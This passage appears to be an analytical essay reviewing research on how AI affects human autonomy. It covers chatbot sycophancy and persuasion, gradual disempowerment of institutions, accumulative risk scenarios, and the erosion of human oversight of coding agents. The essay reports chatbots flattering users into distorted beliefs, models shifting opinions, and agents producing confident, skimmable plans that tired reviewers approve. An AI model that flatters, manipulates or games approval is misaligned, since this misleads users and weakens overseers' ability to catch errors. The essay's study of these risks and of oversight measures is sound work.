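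The accounts of autonomy diverge least on mental illness, because a delusion can damage beliefs, judgement and relationships all at once. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which Bengio and colleagues convert to about 490,000 people. These figures don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. The question of legal responsibility is now before a California court, which has coordinated mental health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding, according to OpenAI's *Update on mental health related work*. Sharma and colleagues think that immediate safety should come before empowerment for people in acute crisis.

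### When the user's own views change

Chatbots can also affect what people believe, most obviously through sycophancy. In the Claude conversations, flattering agreement was the most common source of reality distortion potential, and outright fabrication was rare. Users typically asked for confirmation, got it and built on it, most often about what other people were thinking. If Leila suspects that her sister left her out of a family dinner on purpose, a sycophantic chatbot will agree, and her next message will build on that agreement. Sharma and colleagues also cite an experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which people who had used sycophantic models became less willing to repair a conflict.

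A chatbot can also move people towards views they did not start with. In the writing experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, which Bengio and colleagues cite, a model that favoured one side of an issue shifted both the opinions people expressed in their texts and the opinions they held. Sharma and colleagues would class the change in the texts as action distortion. The change in the writers is harder for them to classify, because they judge actions by the person's values. If the chatbot's drafts keep hinting that Leila's sister is selfish until Leila agrees, her messages will match her views again, and the distortion will seem to have disappeared.

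Sharma and colleagues have a partial reply, because they use "values" to mean deep principles that hold across many situations. Leila's low opinion of her sister might still conflict with her lasting belief in forgiveness. They also accept that people can lose themselves in a relationship for decades without noticing, which a study of single conversations would miss.

A change of opinion need not be a loss of autonomy, since a good friend might have persuaded Leila of the same thing. It matters whether she could examine the reasons and would still accept them if she knew how she had got them. Researchers could test this by telling participants in such an experiment about the model's slant and then checking whether they keep their new opinions.

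### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Researchers would get the most useful evidence by following the same people for a year or more and asking whether, on reflection, they endorse their reliance on AI. Sharma and colleagues call for interviews, analysis across many conversations and randomised trials. To study message-writing, researchers could randomly assign some regular chatbot users to write unaided for a few months. They could then show all the participants a mix of their old messages, some they wrote themselves and some the chatbot wrote, and ask which ones they would endorse.

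If people who could no longer write easily still endorsed the messages a chatbot wrote for them, this would support the view that losing the skill had not mattered. If they disowned many more of those messages than people who had kept the skill did, weaker competence would be a good warning sign of lost autonomy, and choosing between the two accounts would make little practical difference.

Endorsement is an imperfect test, because the Deferential Wife would pass it. People may also misjudge how a chatbot affects them. In the Replika trial, participants who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported better effects on their relationships, but Guingrich and Graziano found no sign of this on their separate measure of social health. Endorsement would be a better test if people were asked after spending some time without the chatbot and learning how it tends to influence its users.

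Some of the disagreement would remain even then. Leila might endorse every message and still be unable to write one, and more data could not show whether that counts as a loss. Mackenzie, in *Relational autonomy*, proposes analysing autonomy along several dimensions, so Leila could have gained in one respect and lost in another. The loss would start to matter in practice if the company changed or withdrew the chatbot, because she would then have to judge the new drafts, or write her own, without having practised either.

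## Do individual losses add up to a danger for society?

Someone who checks an AI's work carelessly, or can no longer write a difficult letter alone, mostly harms herself and the people around her. Bengio and colleagues briefly consider whether many such losses could harm society as a whole, and suggest two ways this might happen, both of which they call "highly speculative". People with weaker decision-making skills might supervise AI systems badly in critical sectors, which would make institutions less accountable over time. Or losses might build up across connected economic, political and social systems until they cross a threshold and cause wider damage.

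The writing group behind that wording included people on both sides of the question. Douglas and Duvenaud helped develop the hypothesis of gradual disempowerment, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that smaller AI harms could accumulate into a catastrophe. Sayash Kapoor, also in the group, is sceptical of such scenarios, and his frequent co-author Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser. The report does not necessarily represent the views of any one contributor, so the phrase is a poor guide to how likely any of them thinks the danger is.

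### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, although nothing guarantees that they will. People influence these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems run on human work and thought. About 60% of US GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%, so most firms depend on people both to make things and to buy them. A government funded by its citizens' taxes has a reason to educate them, and one that orders soldiers to fire on a crowd has to worry that the soldiers may refuse.

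AI could remove this second kind of influence. If AI does most work more cheaply than people, money stops flowing mainly to workers, governments draw their taxes from AI profits, and automated security forces carry out orders that soldiers might refuse. Deliberate influence then weakens too, because employers lose nothing when workers they don't need go on strike. Markets and states already reward some harmful behaviour, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do. The damage can also spread, because companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to lobby against laws that would protect those workers. People might eventually be "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

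Companies replacing staff to keep up with their competitors is enough to cause this, even if nobody plans it and no AI system seeks power.

The closest precedent that Kulveit and colleagues offer is the "rentier state", which gets its income from oil or similar sources and can therefore pay less attention to its citizens. This is some evidence that governments respond less to people they don't depend on. But oil states differ from other countries in many ways, and Norway has stayed a democracy despite its large oil revenues, which suggests that strong institutions can survive such a change. Even the least responsive oil state still needs human officials and police, so the precedent covers only part of the scenario.

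The argument holds even if nobody loses a skill. Suppose a tax office automates its casework, and its former staff can still assess every return as well as ever. If the government introduces an unjust rule, they can no longer slow it down by objecting, because the office runs without them. They have lost some of their agency, and teaching people to think without AI, the obvious remedy for deskilling, would do little to restore it.

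Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, "relative disempowerment", in which people grow richer and enjoy less crime and better public services while their influence shrinks. Whether that would be bad is disputed. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) mentions work by Nyholm that challenges the usual assumption that having control is good and losing it is bad. It would still be a loss of autonomy under the definition Bengio and colleagues use, because agency includes the opportunity to act on one's choices. It would also leave people with little recourse if institutions later began treating them worse.

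### Two ways for human oversight to fail

Bengio and colleagues cite *Gradual Disempowerment* for the claim that weaker decision-making skills could impair people's ability to oversee AI. In that paper, Kulveit and colleagues do expect oversight to fail, but because AI will work on a scale "far too fast, large and complex for humans to oversee", and because companies that insist on strict oversight will lose business to those that don't. Their closest point about lost skills is a prediction that firms and workers will invest less in abilities they expect AI to replace, which they do not connect to oversight.

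Speed is also the main concern in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), which points out that people struggle to monitor agents working at superhuman speed, especially when several interact. An emergency off switch is little help once an agent has done something irreversible. Close supervision is expensive and cancels much of the benefit of an agent that works by itself.

The claim about skills has better support. The August 2026 position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi) argues that supervising agents wears down the skills needed to supervise them. A coding agent, for example, asks its user to approve one step after another, until she stops reading closely. She treats the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do and assumes that code is correct if it passes its tests. Meanwhile she writes less code herself, so she is less likely to notice a subtle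 mistake. Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983, observing that the more a machine does by itself, the less prepared its operator is for its rare failures.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well, and train it accordingly. If tired users approve plans that sound confident and are easy to skim, agents will produce more of them, and users will check even less. They present this as a risk and do not show it happening in a deployed agent. Sharma and colleagues did find that people often rate disempowering conversations highly, which makes the loop more plausible.

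The evidence is stronger for inattention than for a lasting loss of ability. Research cited in the paper found experienced developers taking these shortcuts with coding agents. For lost ability, Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on developers' self-reported difficulties and on Kosmyna and colleagues' brain recordings, which are weak evidence of it. An employer needs to know which problem it has, because a reviewer who is only tired needs a break or a shorter shift, while one who has lost the skill needs regular practice without AI.

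Mitchell and colleagues give two replies to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. The first is that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while keeping track of a plan with many steps. This shows only that agents are harder to supervise, and people do learn hard jobs. The second reply, that agents are changing too quickly for people to adapt, is more persuasive. When Bengio and colleagues finished their report, agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. By late 2026, they often finished tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, so people who had learned to check half an hour's work had to learn to check much larger tasks.

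### Small disruptions and an unknown threshold

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues for an "accumulative" hypothesis, in which AI causes a series of disruptions that society could survive one at a time. Together they weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to the way trivial individual emissions of greenhouse gases add up to a significant total.

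Her illustration is set in 2040, after years of AI-driven manipulation, security breaches, surveillance, unemployment and rights violations. A cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents, and markets crash. Deepfakes have left people too distrustful to organise a common response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Kasirzadeh's scenario does not include lost skills. Manipulation threatens authenticity, and people who feel watched may censor themselves, but the other disruptions are mostly failures of security and the economy. She therefore gives a reason to think that AI harms can compound, but does not show that weaker critical thinking is one of the harms that compound. Her scenario also ends differently from the milder scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, in which the economy thrives and there is no visible breakdown.

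She considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the world is now far more interconnected, citing COVID-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. But the pandemic is weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent, since most economies recovered.

Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting effects. Kasirzadeh answers that this complexity is realistic, and she calls for monitoring and computer simulations. She does not specify where the threshold lies or which early warnings would show that it was close. Until someone does, ten years without crossing the threshold would not count against the hypothesis, because the threshold might be further away.

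### Slow adoption and resistance

Narayanan and Kapoor set out the main opposing view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations and laws change more slowly than technology. They also expect people to stay in control, with a growing share of human work consisting of directing and checking AI.

Slow adoption would not refute Kulveit and colleagues, whose scenario is gradual, but it would give governments more time to respond. The evidence on the speed of adoption is ambiguous. According to the preliminary report that the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence published on 1 July 2026, more than a billion people use conversational AI every week, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, while electricity took decades to reach most households. However,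 widespread chatbot use doesn't show that AI is replacing people in institutions.

Figures on agents would be more relevant, but the best ones measure what agents can do. The panel cites a study in which the length of the software tasks that leading systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. Evidence of how much work people hand over to AI is less complete. For instance, AI-assisted screening of scientific literature may have reduced workloads by roughly 60% in some research settings. That would be a large change in one task, but it would not show that researchers have lost influence over their field.

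The two sides disagree more directly about control. Kulveit and colleagues think competition will put companies that supervise AI closely at a disadvantage. But a company also loses customers if an unsupervised agent deletes their records, so competition can favor supervision too. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how soon people notice mistakes. A bad software update may cause complaints within an hour, whereas a badly drafted law could do harm for years before anyone traces the cause. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people will increasingly work as supervisors, the argument of Mitchell and colleagues becomes more important, because human control would then depend on the abilities that supervision may weaken.

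Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of gradual decline leave out conflict. He accuses both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh of considering only feedback that makes matters worse. He argues that people interpret what is happening to them and organise against it, which can slow or reverse a trend. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it.

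This is partly unfair, because Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate. Kulveit and colleagues argue that attempts to help may backfire. For example, if a government taxes AI companies to support people who have lost their jobs, those people come to rely on a government that no longer depends on them.

But Jedlička is right that neither paper explains when resistance would succeed. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which used its wealth to influence policy and culture for decades. In many countries, governments eventually restricted tobacco anyway, and smoking fell. A defender of the gradual disempowerment argument could answer that tobacco companies never replaced the voters, doctors and officials who turned against them, as AI could. That difference matters only once AI has taken over many of those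 roles, so resistance has its best chance early. Jedlička also thinks the mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause major social conflict.

### From one person to a whole society

The UN panel is about as cautious as Bengio and colleagues on whether individual effects add up to a danger for society. Its report calls the path from individual interactions to outcomes such as civic participation and social cohesion "poorly understood", because existing studies capture moments rather than cumulative effects. The two reports are not fully independent, since Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the panel and its report cites his.

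The UN panel's section on autonomy raises a collective problem that Bengio and colleagues leave out of theirs. Developers optimise AI models for only a small fraction of the world's more than 7,000 languages, so whole communities may have to rely on tools built around other people's assumptions. The rest of the panel's section mostly covers dangers to children, AI companions and the use of chatbots for mental health. It does not define autonomy or discuss lost skills.

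The panel makes a stronger claim in its section on democracy, warning that AI-generated falsehoods and simulated public agreement "corrode the shared reality" that societies need. It cites an experiment in which a model optimised for persuasion shifted opposition voters by up to 25 percentage points, and a count of 82 deepfakes of public figures in 38 countries over one year. These findings show that AI can change people's minds and that some people use it to deceive, but they do not measure whether citizens now agree less about basic facts. The panel's more cautious statement therefore fits the evidence better.

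The argument from lost skills to a danger for society has several steps, and the evidence thins out quickly.

| Step | Evidence so far | What would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| People who use AI check less carefully or lose skills | Experiments, with conflicting results on lasting loss | Tests without AI after months of use |
| This happens to people who supervise important systems | Some studies of doctors and software developers | Tests with planted errors in hospitals, banks and public agencies |
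| Their organisations miss the resulting mistakes | Mostly inference | Audits that find serious errors after human approval |
| Institutions become less responsive to people | Inference, partly from oil states | Elections, strikes and protests change policy less often |
| Failures in different institutions reinforce one another | Inference and invented scenarios | One institution's failure measurably weakens the others |

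Kulveit and colleagues need only the last two steps, since in their scenario institutions stop responding to people whose skills are intact.

An organisation is more likely to miss an AI's errors if its staff all overlook the same ones. Suppose two reviewers each overlook 20% of the errors. If their lapses are unrelated, only 4% of errors get past both, but if they overlook the same errors, 20% do. Reviewers who have all learned to trust the same model may well miss the same errors it does. Bengio and colleagues warn elsewhere in their report that many sectors depend on a small number of models, so one fault can affect all of them at once. They treat this as a technical weakness and don't connect it to autonomy, but it is one of the more plausible ways for many small lapses to become a large failure.

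### Signs of a society-wide loss

One possible sign is how often human reviewers overturn an AI's recommendations. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether reviewers disagree with an agent less over time, or as its work becomes more complex. This figure means little without knowing how many errors the AI makes. For example, if an office's software makes 100 errors a month and reviewers catch 80, they catch 80% of them. Two years later, they overturn only 20 recommendations a month, all of them wrong. If the software now makes 25 errors a month, the reviewers still catch 80%, but if it still makes 100, they catch only 20%.

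To tell these cases apart, the office could have specialists recheck a random sample of decisions without seeing the AI's advice. It could also run reliance drills with planted errors. Mitchell and colleagues consider missed errors direct evidence of declining judgement. They also list as warning signs reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same, and reviewers who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. They acknowledge that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may game the measures. For example, reviewers who know their boss wants a high rate of disagreement can reach it by rejecting sound advice.

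Few governments could combine the results of such tests into a national measure today. The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, but the UN panel finds that nobody has turned human oversight into a measurable requirement. A regulator could start by asking hospitals, banks and benefits offices to run the same planted-error test every year and publish the results.

Other measures are needed to detect the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear. They propose tracking labour's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, how much money AI systems spend unsupervised, and the complexity of legislation. Some of these are weak signs, since laws can become more complex without AI and labour's share can fall because of trade or tax policy. But that share has stayed near 60% in the United States for over a century, so a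 steep and lasting fall would be hard to dismiss. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest measuring whether democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes, which is harder but tracks the loss they fear more directly.

Collecting both kinds of measure would help separate the explanations. If reviewers caught fewer planted errors while people kept their jobs and political influence, Mitchell and colleagues would be right about the problem, and practice without AI might help. Retraining would be the wrong remedy if reviewers did as well as ever while governments and companies became less responsive to people, because lost skills would not have caused the change.
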